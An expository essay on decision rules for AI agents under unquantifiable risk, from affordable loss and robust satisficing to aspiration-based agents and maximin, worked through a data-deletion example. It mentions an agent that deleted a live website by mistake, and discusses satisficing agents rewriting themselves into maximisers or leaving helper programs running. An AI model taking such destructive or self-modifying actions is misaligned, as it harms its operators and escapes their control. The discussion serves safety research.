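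Few founders seem to do the full calculation. Dew and colleagues cite a study of the Swedish labour market that used records of more than 3.3 million people to look for signs of real options reasoning in decisions to start a business. The researchers tentatively concluded that founders mainly tried to limit possible losses by waiting, and did not consider the option to grow.

Maximin, which picks the action with the least bad worst case, is stricter than affordable loss. It would keep a man in a safe job even if the most he could lose on a venture were $100. Affordable loss treats any worst case within his budget as acceptable, so if he can afford to lose $100, that possible loss does not count against the venture.

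### The storage problem with a loss budget

Suppose the company in the storage problem gives its agent a loss budget of 50, or $50,000, for each store of data. Deleting could lose 10,000, so the agent is not allowed to delete the data. Archiving could lose 20, so it is allowed, as is doing nothing. The agent doesn't need to estimate the chance that somebody needs the data.

The company does not have to choose the budget precisely either, because any figure from 20 up to just under 10,000 permits the same two actions. This is an advantage over a large penalty for disaster, under which the choice depends on a precise estimate. But the agent gives up the extra saving from deleting data that nobody needs. And if the company sets the budget below 20, the agent can only do nothing.

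The agent's total possible loss depends on whether the budget covers each action or the whole job. A budget of 50 for the entire clean-up lets the agent archive two stores, with a combined worst loss of 40, but not a third. A budget of 50 per store lets it archive a thousand, with a combined worst loss of 20,000, twice the amount that would ruin the company. It seems very unlikely that all thousand will be needed, but a rule without probabilities cannot take that into account. Dew and colleagues advise founders to stake half of what they can afford to lose so that they can try again, which assumes a total budget divided between attempts.

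Under either budget, the agent still has to choose between archiving and doing nothing. Affordable loss filters the options but doesn't rank those that remain. Founders choose among the ventures they can afford partly by what they care about. Sarasvathy adds that they also consider which partners are ready to commit and what those partners could help build. An agent clearing out storage has no equivalent of these criteria, so the company has to supply a second rule.

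One option is to take the permitted action with the largest possible saving, which here is to archive. But the agent would then archive even if it knew there was a 90% chance that somebody needed the data, and would lose an average of 12 each time. Founders run the same risk. Dew and colleagues expect affordable loss to persuade more people to start companies, including some whose ventures have a negative expected value. More ventures would then fail, although each failure would cost less.

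Predict-then-optimise is a better candidate for choosing among the remaining actions. The budget has excluded deletion, the one option for which a small error in the estimate could be ruinous. The agent now only has to judge whether the chance that somebody needs the data is above or below 75%, rather than 0.4%. A rough estimate is usually enough for that, and if the agent archives by mistake, it loses at most 20.

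Like the founders, the agent can also reshape a project until it fits the budget. Deletion would fit if the agent first copied the data to cheaper storage, which amounts to archiving it. But some tasks have no version that fits. Dew and colleagues accept that founders who follow the rule will nearly always invest less than a successful venture turns out to need, and may miss markets that grow fast and need a lot of money early. They suggest that ventures in those markets may need investors who rely on prediction.

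### How expert founders decide

Sarasvathy derived the principle from a study in which 27 experienced entrepreneurs thought aloud while making typical decisions in starting a company. They had founded large and lasting firms and had more than 15 years of experience across several ventures. One of them, whom she quotes in her teaching note, advised, "Never take any risk if you can help it." Dew, Sarasvathy and colleagues later compared the experts with 37 MBA students who had worked on the same kind of problem. They reported that the experts were significantly more likely than the students to attend to possible losses and to use affordable loss. A comparison with experienced managers gave the same result.

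In earlier work comparing entrepreneurs with bankers, Sarasvathy and two colleagues found a similar pattern. The entrepreneurs looked for options with less predicted variation and lower predicted returns. They chose a level of risk they were comfortable with and then tried to improve the return. The bankers picked projects with high predicted returns and trusted their analysis to control the losses.

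People who think aloud report their reasoning as it happens, so they have less chance to tidy it up than they would in an interview. But the problems were hypothetical, so nobody lost money by answering badly.

Survivor bias is a more serious difficulty. Sarasvathy selected her experts because they had succeeded. Perhaps many other founders followed the same rule and failed, or stayed so small that nobody studied them. The comparison with students does not help, because the two groups also differed in age, wealth and much else. People who have already made a fortune can more easily talk calmly about what they are prepared to lose. The same bias affects a survey, cited by Dew and colleagues, of founders on one year's *Inc.* 500, a list of fast-growing American companies. Only 12% of these founders had done formal market research before they started, but nobody knows the figure for companies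 that never made the list.

Not all famously successful entrepreneurs limited their losses. Dew and colleagues note that the potter Josiah Wedgwood staked his entire net worth at least once, that Thomas Edison came close to bankruptcy, and that Hershey and Heinz each went bankrupt more than once. They wonder whether setting a limit in advance would have prevented some of these episodes, and say they know of no historical study of the question.

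### Whether founders who limit their losses do better

Studies relating affordable loss to business performance have had conflicting results. A meta-analysis by Stuart Read and two colleagues covered 35 articles and 9,897 ventures, according to Dew and colleagues. In it, three other effectual principles were associated with better performance, but affordable loss had no significant association. This is weak evidence against the rule, because only four of the studies had measured anything the researchers could relate to it.

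A later survey found a negative link between affordable loss and business performance. *Get It Together!*, by Smolka, Verheul and colleagues, analysed answers from 1,453 people in 25 countries who were running a business while enrolled at a university. The founders rated their agreement with statements about how they had set up their company, and rated its sales, market share and profit against those of competitors on a seven-point scale. Causal reasoning was associated with higher performance ratings (coefficient 0.23), as was effectuation as a whole (0.12). Affordable loss had a small but statistically significant negative coefficient (−0.06).

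Smolka and colleagues had expected it to be positive. They explain the result by noting that firms usually do better when their founders commit more resources, and conclude that the value of the rule "lies in loss avoidance and not in increased performance". This is plausible and fits the rule's purpose, but the survey could not test it because it reached only people who still had a business. It excluded both those who had lost everything on a venture and those who had failed with small losses and moved on, so it provides little evidence about the size of losses. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because a founder whose company is doing badly may start to watch losses more closely. Most of these firms were tiny. Half had no employees, and median sales were about €12,500 a year.

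Other studies are more favorable to affordable loss. Martina's review lists one that found a positive link between affordable loss and firm performance. Another linked it to more efficient research and development, but only in highly innovative projects.

Supporters of effectuation often cite *Prediction and control under uncertainty* (Wiltbank, Read and colleagues, 2009), a survey of 121 angel investors, wealthy people who put their own money into young companies. The survey covered 1,038 investments, of which 414 had ended. Of those 414, 64% lost money and 20% returned more than 100% a year. Each investor also read about an imaginary invention and rated possible next steps, some based on forecasting and others on shaping events, which the study calls control. Investors who put more emphasis on control had fewer investments that lost money (*p* = 0.04), but did not have significantly fewer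 big successes.

Dew and colleagues present this as evidence about strategies "such as affordable loss", but the study gives the rule little direct support. None of the eight statements used to measure control mentions a limit on losses, though they include imagining courses of action and enlisting the help of acquaintances. The researchers had predicted that investors who emphasised control would make smaller investments, because of affordable loss, but they found no such pattern, although investors who emphasised prediction did make larger ones. They also counted losing investments without regard to size, so an investor who lost $10,000 counted the same as one who lost $500,000. Affordable loss is meant to make losses smaller, and it could do that without making them any rarer. Only 23% of those approached replied, and the analysis of losses rests on 70 investors, so it could easily have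 missed a difference in big successes.

Most of this research relies on what founders say about themselves. *Stop Asking Entrepreneurs What They Think* (2025), a summary published by the entrepreneurship school SSES, describes a situational test that Sonia Koller, Gorkan Ahmetoglu and Ute Stephan wrote to improve on this. Entrepreneurs taking the test say what they would do next in short, realistic business situations. Each answer represents one way of reasoning, such as planning ahead or keeping losses manageable. The researchers gave the test to 176 entrepreneurs in the UK and followed them for 14 months, with 93 still in the study at the end.

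Entrepreneurs who favoured affordable loss limited their spending, those who favoured planning attracted more funding, and those who preferred to work with partners reported more progress. The older questionnaires had almost no link with later success, which casts doubt on surveys that depend on them. Smolka and colleagues adapted the most widely used of these questionnaires, and Lew and Smith criticise it for treating affordable loss as one part of effectuation instead of a separate rule.

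The situational test offers the most direct evidence that people who reason by affordable loss put less at risk. However, it relies on what participants said they would do, not on observed behavior. Nearly half the participants had also dropped out by the end, and they may well have included people whose businesses had collapsed.

### Simulated contests with prediction

Founders who could predict well enough would have less reason to limit themselves to what they can afford to lose. Welter and Kim (2017), in *Effectuation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, tested how accurate those predictions would need to be. They simulated firms searching for a profitable business design, some by effectual and some by causal reasoning. The effectual firms did better unless the causal firms could predict the future correctly more than 75% of the time. This held in both the settings the researchers labelled risky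 and those they labelled uncertain.

The simulation does not justify giving AI agents the same threshold and letting them optimise once their forecasts pass 75%. Arend (2022), in *Balancing the perceptions of NK modelling with critical insights*, examined how the simulation works. Each firm is a string of zeros and ones that stand for choices about its product or methods, and every possible string has a score. The scores form a landscape of peaks and valleys that shifts from time to time, and the firms change their strings to climb it.

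Arend's main objection is that the model omits much of what defines effectuation, including affordable loss. No firm in the model decides how much it can bear to lose. He also rejects its versions of risk and uncertainty, because an unchanging landscape is not the same as a known set of outcomes with known probabilities. In his view, the simulation clearly shows only that firms that revise their plans often do better in a changing landscape than firms that stick to them, unless the latter can predict very accurately where the peaks will be. This finding about flexibility is sensible, but it doesn't establish how accurate an agent must be to safely drop its loss budget. An agent that is right about 75% of stores would still ruin the company if it deleted one of the others and somebody needed the data.

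*Prediction and control* (2017), another simulation of founders' search methods, reached the more cautious conclusion that success requires a match between the idea, the context and the search method.

Arend and two co-authors had criticised the theory itself some years earlier, in 2015, arguing that effectuation was incomplete and calling for better measures of it. Sarasvathy and three of her regular co-authors replied the following year. Smolka and colleagues quote a passage from the reply in which they concede that researchers still need to set out "useful ways to mix and match predictive and non-predictive strategies". Sarasvathy had never claimed that effectuation was the better method in general. The concession still matters for AI agents, because a rule that only filters options has to be combined with another rule to make a decision.

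Smolka and colleagues' data give some support to combining effectuation with causal reasoning. Founders who relied mostly on effectuation rated their firms' performance lower than founders who used both approaches about equally, while those who relied mostly on causal reasoning rated theirs as high as the mixed group did. Combining planning with experiments was associated with better performance, but combining planning with affordable loss made no significant difference.

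### The stake and the largest possible loss

Affordable loss does not require probabilities because it assumes that the founder knows the worst case. Dew and colleagues base the rule on the idea that a founder cannot calculate what a new kind of venture will earn but can calculate the loss if it fails, which is whatever he has invested. Their chart of a venture's life uses a single curve for both the money invested so far and the money lost if the venture fails at that point.

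This assumption is reasonable for the man with $250,000, provided that he has not personally guaranteed the company's debts and that its product harms nobody. He pays his stake in advance and cannot lose more than that.

An AI agent often spends nothing up front. Deleting a store of data takes one command and almost no money, so a budget that counted only the agent's spending would let it delete everything. The budget of 50 ruled out deletion only because somebody had already entered a loss of 10,000 in the table. The agent did not need to know how likely that loss was, but the loss had to be listed at roughly the right size. The agent that erased Grigorev's live website had mistaken it for a duplicate, and the loss of a duplicate would fit within almost any budget.

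## Satisficing: settling for good enough

A loss budget limits what an agent may risk but does not specify how much it should try to gain. Satisficing, which the American social scientist Herbert Simon proposed in 1955, sets this amount as an aspiration level, and the agent accepts the first option that reaches it.

Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* gives the example of a man selling his house who considers $15,000 an acceptable price. Offers arrive one at a time, and he takes the first that is high enough. He has to answer each buyer before he hears from the next, so he may accept $16,000 and miss a later offer of $25,000. To calculate the best price to hold out for each day, which equals what he can expect to get by waiting, he would need almost complete information about the probabilities of future offers. A seller without that information sets a high acceptable price at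 first, watches what people offer and adjusts it. More generally, Simon suggested that the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find.

Simon wanted to describe how people with limited time and knowledge make reasonable choices, and safety was not his main concern. He estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ variations. A player who looks for a clearly winning position, instead of the best move, might need to examine fewer than 100 of them.

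One version of his rule does protect against disaster: the agent accepts an action only if every possible outcome is satisfactory, so it needs no probabilities. In the storage problem, no action passes with a target of 50 (in thousands of dollars, as before) or any other positive target, because doing nothing gains nothing and archiving might lose 20. If the agent lowers its target until an action passes, the first to pass is doing nothing, at zero. Archiving passes at −20 and deleting only at −10,000, so a target of −50 permits the same actions as a loss budget of 50.

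The agent can also keep its target and look for more options. Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one choice led to either a large profit or ruin, with odds that nobody could calculate. They were extremely reluctant to stick to the listed choices and tried to invent others that depended less on the uncertain event. An agent in the storage problem could similarly ask who owns the data.

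The agent loses this protection if it applies its target to the average outcome instead. If the estimated chance that somebody needs the data is 0.1%, deleting and archiving both average more than 50, so the agent takes whichever it examines first.

### Robust satisficing

That estimate of 0.1% may be badly wrong. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap decision theory, a method for choosing between options based on how much error each can tolerate. According to Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*, it grew out of his work on the reliability of mechanical systems.

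*What Makes a Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2010) explains the idea with the example of a student choosing a college. She could score each college on everything that matters to her, weight the scores and pick the highest total. But her scores are guesses, her priorities may change, and she cannot know whether she will get along with her roommate. Schwartz and his colleagues suggest that she instead pick the college most likely to be satisfactory even if her estimates are wrong. They call this robust satisficing.

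The formal version starts from a best guess *ũ* of some uncertain quantity *u*. Around the guess is a family of sets *U*(*α*, *ũ*), which contain more and more possible values as the error *α* grows. If *R*(*q*, *u*) is the payoff of action *q* and *r* is the lowest acceptable payoff, the robustness of the action is

*α̂*(*q*, *r*) = the largest *α* for which *R*(*q*, *u*) ≥ *r* for every *u* in *U*(*α*, *ũ*).

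The agent takes the action with the greatest robustness. Ben-Haim (2020), in *Robust-Satisficing Behavior*, contrasts this with ordinary optimising, in which the agent treats the guess as right and takes the action with the largest *R*(*q*, *ũ*).

In the storage problem, let *u* be the chance that somebody needs the data, with a best guess of zero. Deleting has an average payoff of 100 − 10,100*u*, which meets a target of 50 as long as *u* is no higher than about 0.5%. Archiving has an average payoff of 60 − 80*u*, which meets the target as long as *u* is no higher than 12.5%. Doing nothing never meets it. The agent therefore archives, because the best guess can be off by about 25 times as much as with deleting before the payoff falls below the target.

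The choice changes with the target:

| Target | Deleting tolerates | Archiving tolerates | Doing nothing tolerates | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 75% | any chance | Do nothing |
| 20 | 0.8% | 50% | misses the target | Archive |
| 50 | 0.5% | 12.5% | misses the target | Archive |
| 80 | 0.2% | misses the target | misses the target | Delete |

With a target of 80, the same rule picks the catastrophic action, because archiving can never save more than 60. The rule switches to that action at a target of about 59.7. With a target of zero or below, the agent does nothing, because no error can make that option fall short. The agent is both safe and useful only if the company sets the target between zero and about 59.7, and a manager who has seen the storage bill but not the table could easily ask for 80.

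Adjusting the target, as Simon suggested, makes this worse. An agent that archives one store after another and saves 60 each time would reach its target easily and so raise it. Once the target passed 59.7, the agent would start deleting.

Robustness depends only on whether an action reaches the target, so missing it by 20 counts the same as missing it by 10,000. This makes sense for an animal that will starve tonight unless it finds a certain amount of food. If the reliable feeding ground offers too little, the animal should gamble on an unreliable one. Biologists study such behaviour as risk-sensitive foraging, and *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) cites work that models it with satisficing rules. Ignoring the size of a shortfall makes less sense for a company that hoped to save 80, because saving only 60 would not threaten its survival.

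Ben-Haim also supports the rule with what he calls proxy theorems. He proved that, under particular conditions, any change that makes a decision more robust also makes it more likely to reach the target, even though nobody knows the probability. But Ben-Haim (2010) adds that this probability may be very small, and the theorems do not cover how bad a failure would be.

A company can fix much of this by adding a second requirement, and Ben-Haim notes that info-gap can handle several at once. If the agent must save 80 and never risk losing more than 50, no action in the table qualifies, and the agent has to report that the target is out of reach. Satisficing and affordable loss work well together because a loss budget rules out deletion, and a modest target gives the agent a reason to archive instead of doing nothing.

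### Is it maximin under another name?

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, info-gap's most persistent critic, argues in *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* that its measure of robustness is inherently local, meaning that it covers only values around the best guess. Suppose that one plan misses its target only if the company receives 11 or 12 requests for data a day, and another misses it whenever there are more than 15. If the best guess is 10, the second plan tolerates a larger error, so the agent picks it. Yet at 100 requests a day, only the first plan would work.

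Ben-Haim replies that the analysis is not confined to small errors, because the sets around the guess usually grow without limit. He also says that nobody has to believe the guess, since the point is to find out how wrong it can be. This only partly answers the objection, because the calculation for each action stops at the first value where the action fails, and nothing beyond that value affects the action's score. Ben-Haim concedes that a different guess will usually change the decision.

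In the storage problem, this locality matters little, because deleting and archiving both get steadily worse as the chance rises. An error that nobody modelled is more dangerous. An agent that has mistaken a live website for a duplicate could calculate that deleting it is very robust, because its sets vary only how large the loss of a duplicate would be.

Sniedovich's other main objection is that info-gap is a form of maximin. In the maximin version, the agent chooses an action and an error size *α*, and an opponent then picks the worst value within that error. The agent scores *α* if it still reaches the target and zero otherwise. The highest score it can guarantee is the largest robustness of any action, so the robust satisficer is solving a maximin problem.

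Ben-Haim accepts that any robust satisficer's choice can be described afterwards as maximin, by supposing that the agent had a suitable belief about the largest possible error. He denies that the two rules are the same, because an agent with a fixed belief may choose differently under each. In the storage problem, suppose the agent is sure that the chance is at most 1%. The worst average is then −1 for deleting and 59.2 for archiving, so maximin picks archiving. With a target of 80, which neither action can guarantee, robust satisficing picks deleting.

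In *When the Info-Gap Spin Goes Marching in!*, Sniedovich argues that such differences in behaviour are not evidence that the models differ. He and Ben-Haim can both be right, because the two rules share a mathematical form but start from different information. To use maximin, the agent needs to know how large the error could be, whereas to use robust satisficing, it needs to know what result is acceptable. Ben-Haim presents the different choices as an advantage of his rule, because the agent gets the result it needs in a wider range of cases. In the storage problem, choosing the option that works in the wider range of cases means deleting the data.

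### Why settle for good enough?

Simon argued for satisficing because people cannot do all the calculations that optimising requires. This argument would be weaker for a fast enough computer. Schwartz and colleagues argue that the information needed for meaningful probabilities is often unavailable, which would be a problem for a computer too. They therefore defend robust satisficing as a standard of good decision-making in its own right. Maximising expected utility without this information may even be self-deceptive, since it involves inventing numbers.

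Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, examine whether this holds up. They focus on Robust Decision Making, a method from the RAND Corporation in which analysts simulate policies in many possible futures. Robalino and Lempert, for example, used 1,611 combinations of assumptions to compare carbon taxes alone with a mix of taxes and technology subsidies, looking for a policy with low regret across these futures.

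Mogensen and Thorstad's first worry is that a measure of robustness may be an implicit probability. If analysts count the futures in which a policy does well, they in effect give each future the same weight. The result then depends on how they divide up the futures, as it does under the principle of insufficient reason. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that this worry may have an answer. Info-gap avoids this form of it by ranking actions by the size of the error they tolerate instead of counting futures. Ben-Haim stresses that an info-gap model is consistent with infinitely many probability distributions and does not favour a uniform one. But the agent must still choose how to measure the size of an error, and that choice can affect the ranking when several things are uncertain at once.

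They also ask why anyone who values robustness should settle for satisfactory results when they could optimise in a way that accounts for robustness. Their answer draws on approval voting, in which voters approve as many candidates as they like and the candidate with the most approvals wins. They treat each possible future as a voter that approves every policy with satisfactory results in that future. If approval voting is a fair way to combine the views of many people, a similar rule may be a reasonable way to combine results across many futures.

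The analogy with approval voting is less convincing where one outcome is ruinous. With a target of 50, deleting and archiving each get only the vote of the column in which nobody needs the data. They tie even though the loss from failure is 500 times as large if the agent deletes, because an approval ballot doesn't record how bad a voter thinks a candidate would be.

Mogensen and Thorstad mention the argument that an option which does well in every future somebody has thought of may also be more likely to avoid catastrophe in futures nobody has thought of. They are not sure they would endorse it, and the mistaken deletion of a live website is a clear counterexample. If the argument held, it would matter a great deal for agents with incomplete lists of outcomes.

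### Robust satisficing in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers mostly use a newer version of robust satisficing, which Long and colleagues proposed in 2023. It takes account of how far an action falls short of its target. The agent starts from an estimated probability distribution and looks for the action with the smallest number *k* such that

shortfall below the target ≤ *k* × distance between the true distribution and the estimate

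for every possible true distribution. A small *k*, which researchers call low fragility, means that results worsen slowly as the estimate gets worse.

If the estimated chance in the storage problem is zero and distance is measured as the change in that chance, a target of 50 gives a *k* of 70 for archiving and 10,050 for deleting, so the agent archives. With a target of 80, archiving falls short even if the estimate is perfect, so the agent deletes, with a *k* of 10,080. The unsafe target still leads to the catastrophic action, but the danger is now visible in the high *k*. The company could tell the agent to reject any action with a *k* above 1,000, though choosing this cap requires some idea of how large a loss the company can bear.

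This version is also harder to reduce to a worst-case rule. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) reports that, under suitable conditions, satisficing and worst-case optimisation over an ambiguity set can share the same family of solutions once targets are translated into set sizes. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) gives examples where this fails. In one, worst-case optimisation always picks one of two decisions, depending on how much error the designer allows for, while the only satisficing solution is a third decision.

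Statistical guarantees for these methods are still limited. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) explains that Long and colleagues wanted robustness without the excessive caution of worst-case methods, and that most later research has dealt with computation and applications. Li and colleagues gave the first statistical guarantee in 2024. It limits a trained model's error in new conditions to an amount that grows in proportion to the distance between the old conditions and the new. But relaxing the target loosens this guarantee with no provable gain in robustness, even though users of satisficing accept a lower target in order to become more robust.

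Satisficing has worked well in experiments on narrower problems. *Maximally Robust Satisficing Bayesian Optimization* (2026) covers searches in which each trial is expensive, such as finding good settings for a machine. Its algorithm looks for the settings that could later drift furthest in any direction while still giving results above a threshold. It did far better than both robust and ordinary alternatives on a range of artificial and real problems. However, the inputs were accurate during the search and became unreliable only afterwards, so the algorithm could safely learn how nearby settings performed, whereas an agent that has found an unlabelled store of data cannot safely test a few deletions before deciding what to do.

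### Extreme means to a modest target

Some AI safety researchers hoped that a satisficing agent would be safer than a maximising one, because it would stop once it had done enough. In their standard thought experiment, an AI system told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole world into paperclips. A system that only had to make nine would seem to have no reason to go so far.

Stuart Armstrong disputed this in a 2011 blog post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. He considered an agent that aims only for a set level of expected utility and can rewrite its own program. An agent that maximises some quantity will on average get at least as much of it as one that satisfices. Turning itself into a maximiser is therefore an easy way for the agent to reach its target, and may be simpler than working out a plan. Armstrong concluded that people should assume satisficers are as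 dangerous as maximisers unless there are very good safeguards against this kind of self-modification.

A reader supplied an example in which a satisficer can succeed only by rewriting itself. Sally has a target of nine paperclips and enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, then ten if she refuses the nine. As a satisficer, she would accept the nine and average 8.5, below her target, whereas as a maximiser she would hold out for ten and average nine. To reach her target, she therefore has to become a maximiser before the coin lands.

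Other readers objected that a satisficer already on course to reach its target has no motive to become a maximiser. That is correct, but nothing deters it either, because becoming a maximiser is another action that reaches the target and the rule gives no way to choose among such actions. In the storage problem, an agent with a target of 50 might archive the data, or it might write a program that cuts storage costs throughout the company and leave it running. One reader thought such a helper program was the more realistic danger, since it could carry on after the agent itself was satisfied.

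Another proposal was to cap the utility itself, so that nine paperclips are worth as much as ten or a million. Sally would then be indifferent between the two prizes and would not need to rewrite herself. The cap also stops the agent from accepting a tiny chance of a huge number of paperclips because the average is high. But Armstrong pointed out that such an agent is still a maximiser. It can always make itself slightly more certain that it has nine paperclips, for example by recounting them, and might use unlimited resources to do so.

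Armstrong returned to the problem in 2017 with *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers*. He described an agent that tries to keep its expected utility between a lower and an upper limit. In general it won't become a maximiser of that utility, because a maximiser would overshoot the upper limit. It might still become a maximiser of something else, such as a score that is one inside the range and zero outside it. Armstrong did not think the design was directly useful, but later work developed the idea of an upper limit much further.

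### Aspiration-based agents

Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, leads the SatisfIA project, which designs agents around such ranges. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* starts from the premise that there may be no goal a powerful AI system could safely maximise. The agent instead receives an aspiration, which is a set of acceptable results, and never tries to maximise a function of the state of the world.

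Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, give the main algorithm. The aspiration can involve several quantities. For example, a shopping agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most a euro each. The agent uses a model of its surroundings to work backwards from the end of the task and find which average totals it can achieve from each situation. It then picks a candidate action fairly freely. If that action alone would take the average outside the acceptable set, the agent randomises between it and others that pull the average back. After seeing what happens, it updates its aspiration for the remaining steps so that it stays achievable. Dima and colleagues proved that the average total ends up in the acceptable set if this was possible at the start.

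An upper limit on the average gives little protection by itself. Suppose the company asks for average savings between 40 and 70, and the agent estimates a 0.1% chance that somebody needs the data. Archiving is worth 59.9, which is within the range, while deleting is worth 89.9, which is above it. But the agent could also meet the aspiration by deleting with 60% probability and otherwise doing nothing, which averages 53.9 and will probably destroy the data.

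The design therefore uses secondary criteria to choose among adequate actions. The first is to prefer actions whose results vary little. At a 0.1% chance, the standard deviation of the payoff is about 2.5 for archiving and 319 for deleting, so this criterion strongly favours archiving. The second is to stay close to a default way of acting, perhaps one learned from people. The third is to avoid situations in which the agent could cause disorder around it, by malfunction or on purpose. Dima and colleagues measure this by how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried.

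They advise against taking the action with the best safety score, because optimising that score could also have unintended consequences. Instead, they have the agent pick actions at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(−*β* × score), where a higher score is worse and *β* sets how strongly the scores count. They argue that a random adequate action is very unlikely to be harmful in some special way. This is plausible when there are thousands of adequate actions and few are dangerous, but in the storage problem one of the three actions is catastrophic. Even if *β* times the difference in scores is 5, the agent will delete about once for every 150 times it archives, which is far too often for a company with a thousand stores. A loss budget that removes deletion before the agent randomises would prevent this.

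The guarantee also depends on the agent's model. The algorithm assumes that the agent knows the probability of every result of every action, which the agent does not know under unquantifiable uncertainty. If the agent wrongly puts the chance that somebody needs the data at zero, deleting appears to have no variation, and the criterion no longer favours archiving. This error would affect a default way of acting less, because the default does not depend on that estimate.

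The project leaves Armstrong's worry partly open. According to its introduction, an agent might get others to maximise on its behalf, but that problem is outside the project's scope. The project also requires developers to write the decision procedure by hand and keep it separate from the agent's knowledge. That rules out agents whose choices come straight from a single large neural network, as in many agents built on language models.

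Tests so far have been small. Dima and colleagues ran simulations in randomly generated environments with two actions per step, to see how quickly the algorithm could find the plans it needs. The number of attempts seemed to grow only in proportion to the number of quantities in the aspiration. They also mention preliminary signs that an agent could learn the necessary values from experience when there is only one quantity. These experiments tested whether the method is practical, not whether aspiration-based agents cause harm less often than maximising ones. The last post Heitzig lists in the project's series dates from July 2024, and a newer project of his approaches safety through empowerment instead.

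## Guarding against the worst case

An aspiration-based agent has to know how likely each result of each action is. Worst-case rules need less information. Some need only a list of possible outcomes, and others need a range of probabilities. An agent following such a rule assumes that whatever it does not know will turn out badly for the action it is considering, then picks the action that does best under that assumption.

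### Maximin and minimax regret

Under maximin, the simplest of these rules, an agent chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the storage problem, the worst outcome is −10,000 for deleting, −20 for archiving and zero for doing nothing, so the agent does nothing. It would do the same if archiving saved $60 million instead of $60,000, because only each option's lowest payoff counts. The usual complaint that worst-case rules prevent useful action applies more to maximin than to any of its refinements.

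Even maximin favours doing nothing only because the null action is perfectly safe in the table. Suppose the old storage system might fail and destroy the data. Doing nothing could then lose 10,000 as well, and a maximin agent would archive the data. How active such an agent is therefore depends on what its owner assumes will happen if it does nothing.

Minimax regret, which Savage proposed in 1951, also counts missed gains. The agent works out the regret of each action in each column of the table, then picks the action whose largest regret is smallest.

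| Action | Regret if nobody needs the data | Regret if somebody needs it | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Archive | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The agent archives. Doing nothing no longer looks free, because it may forgo a saving of 100.

However, minimax regret does not limit losses, because it treats a missed gain as equivalent to a loss of the same size. If deleting unneeded data saved 20,000 instead of 100, the largest regret would be 19,940 for archiving and 20,000 for doing nothing, but still 10,000 for deleting. The agent would then delete the data and risk ruining the company to avoid missing the 20,000 saving.

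Adding an option that the agent does not take can also change its choice. Suppose the agent could catalogue the data and offer it to other departments, which would lose 100 if nobody needs it and gain 150 if somebody does. The best payoff in the second column rises from zero to 150. The largest regret is now 170 for archiving, 150 for doing nothing and 200 for cataloguing, so the agent does nothing. Whoever writes the list of options can therefore influence the decision without changing the original payoffs.

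### A range of probabilities

Neither rule uses anything the agent knows about the chances. A company may have no basis for a single figure and still be confident that the chance of somebody needing the data is between 0.1% and 5%. In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave a rule for such cases. The agent calculates the expected utility of an action under every distribution in its ambiguity set and keeps the lowest figure. It then takes the action whose lowest figure is highest. In symbols, the value of an action *f* is

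*J*(*f*) = the smallest value of E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)] for any distribution *P* in the ambiguity set *C*.

In the storage problem, the worst chance for both deleting and archiving is 5%. Archiving is then worth 60 − 80 × 0.05 = 56, deleting is worth 100 − 10,100 × 0.05 = −405, and doing nothing is worth zero, so the agent archives. It would also archive for any other upper limit between about 0.4% and 75%, and the lower limit makes no difference. The rule would be the same as predict-then-optimise if the set contained only one probability, and the same as maximin if it contained every probability from zero to one, in which case the agent would do nothing.

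Gilboa and Schmeidler, like Savage, derived their rule from axioms about how a reasonable person ranks actions. Standard theory requires that if the person prefers *f* to *g*, mixing both with any third action in the same proportions leaves the preference unchanged. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third action has the same result in every state. The restriction matters because an action with varying results might offset *g*'s poor results in some states but not *f*'s.

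They also added an axiom called uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two equally good actions is at least as good as either. Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, shows why an agent might want to mix. A bet on black or a bet on yellow might have no chance of winning, because all 60 balls could be the other colour. But if the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between the two colours, it wins with probability one third, however many of the 60 balls are black. An expected-utility agent that is indifferent between the two bets gains nothing from the coin.

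Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person who satisfies these axioms, along with more ordinary consistency axioms, ranks actions as if comparing their lowest expected utilities over some set of distributions. The person's preferences determine that set uniquely, unless they are indifferent between all actions.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* defines two standards using the same set of distributions. A choice is "objectively rational" if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every distribution in the set, and "subjectively rational" if its lowest expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's lowest. With a range of 0.1% to 5%, archiving is objectively rational compared with doing nothing, but not compared with deleting, which has a higher expected utility at 0.1% and a lower one at 5%. The agent's preference for archiving over deleting therefore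 rests on caution, and somebody with the same information could reasonably disagree.

### An adversary who pays for changes

A range of probabilities has a sharp cutoff. If the range ends at 5%, the agent takes a chance of 5% fully into account and ignores one of 5.1%. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted a rule with a more gradual cutoff from control engineering. Their paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* distinguishes three problems. Under risk, the probabilities are known. Under ambiguity, the decision-maker has several models and does not know how much weight to give each. Under misspecification, a model's probabilities are wrong in some unknown way.

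The rule for misspecification starts with a baseline model that the agent uses but does not fully trust. An imagined adversary can change the baseline probabilities to hurt the agent, but incurs a penalty that grows with the size of the change. QuantEcon's *Risk and Model Uncertainty*, an online lecture, calls this adversary an "evil alter ego".

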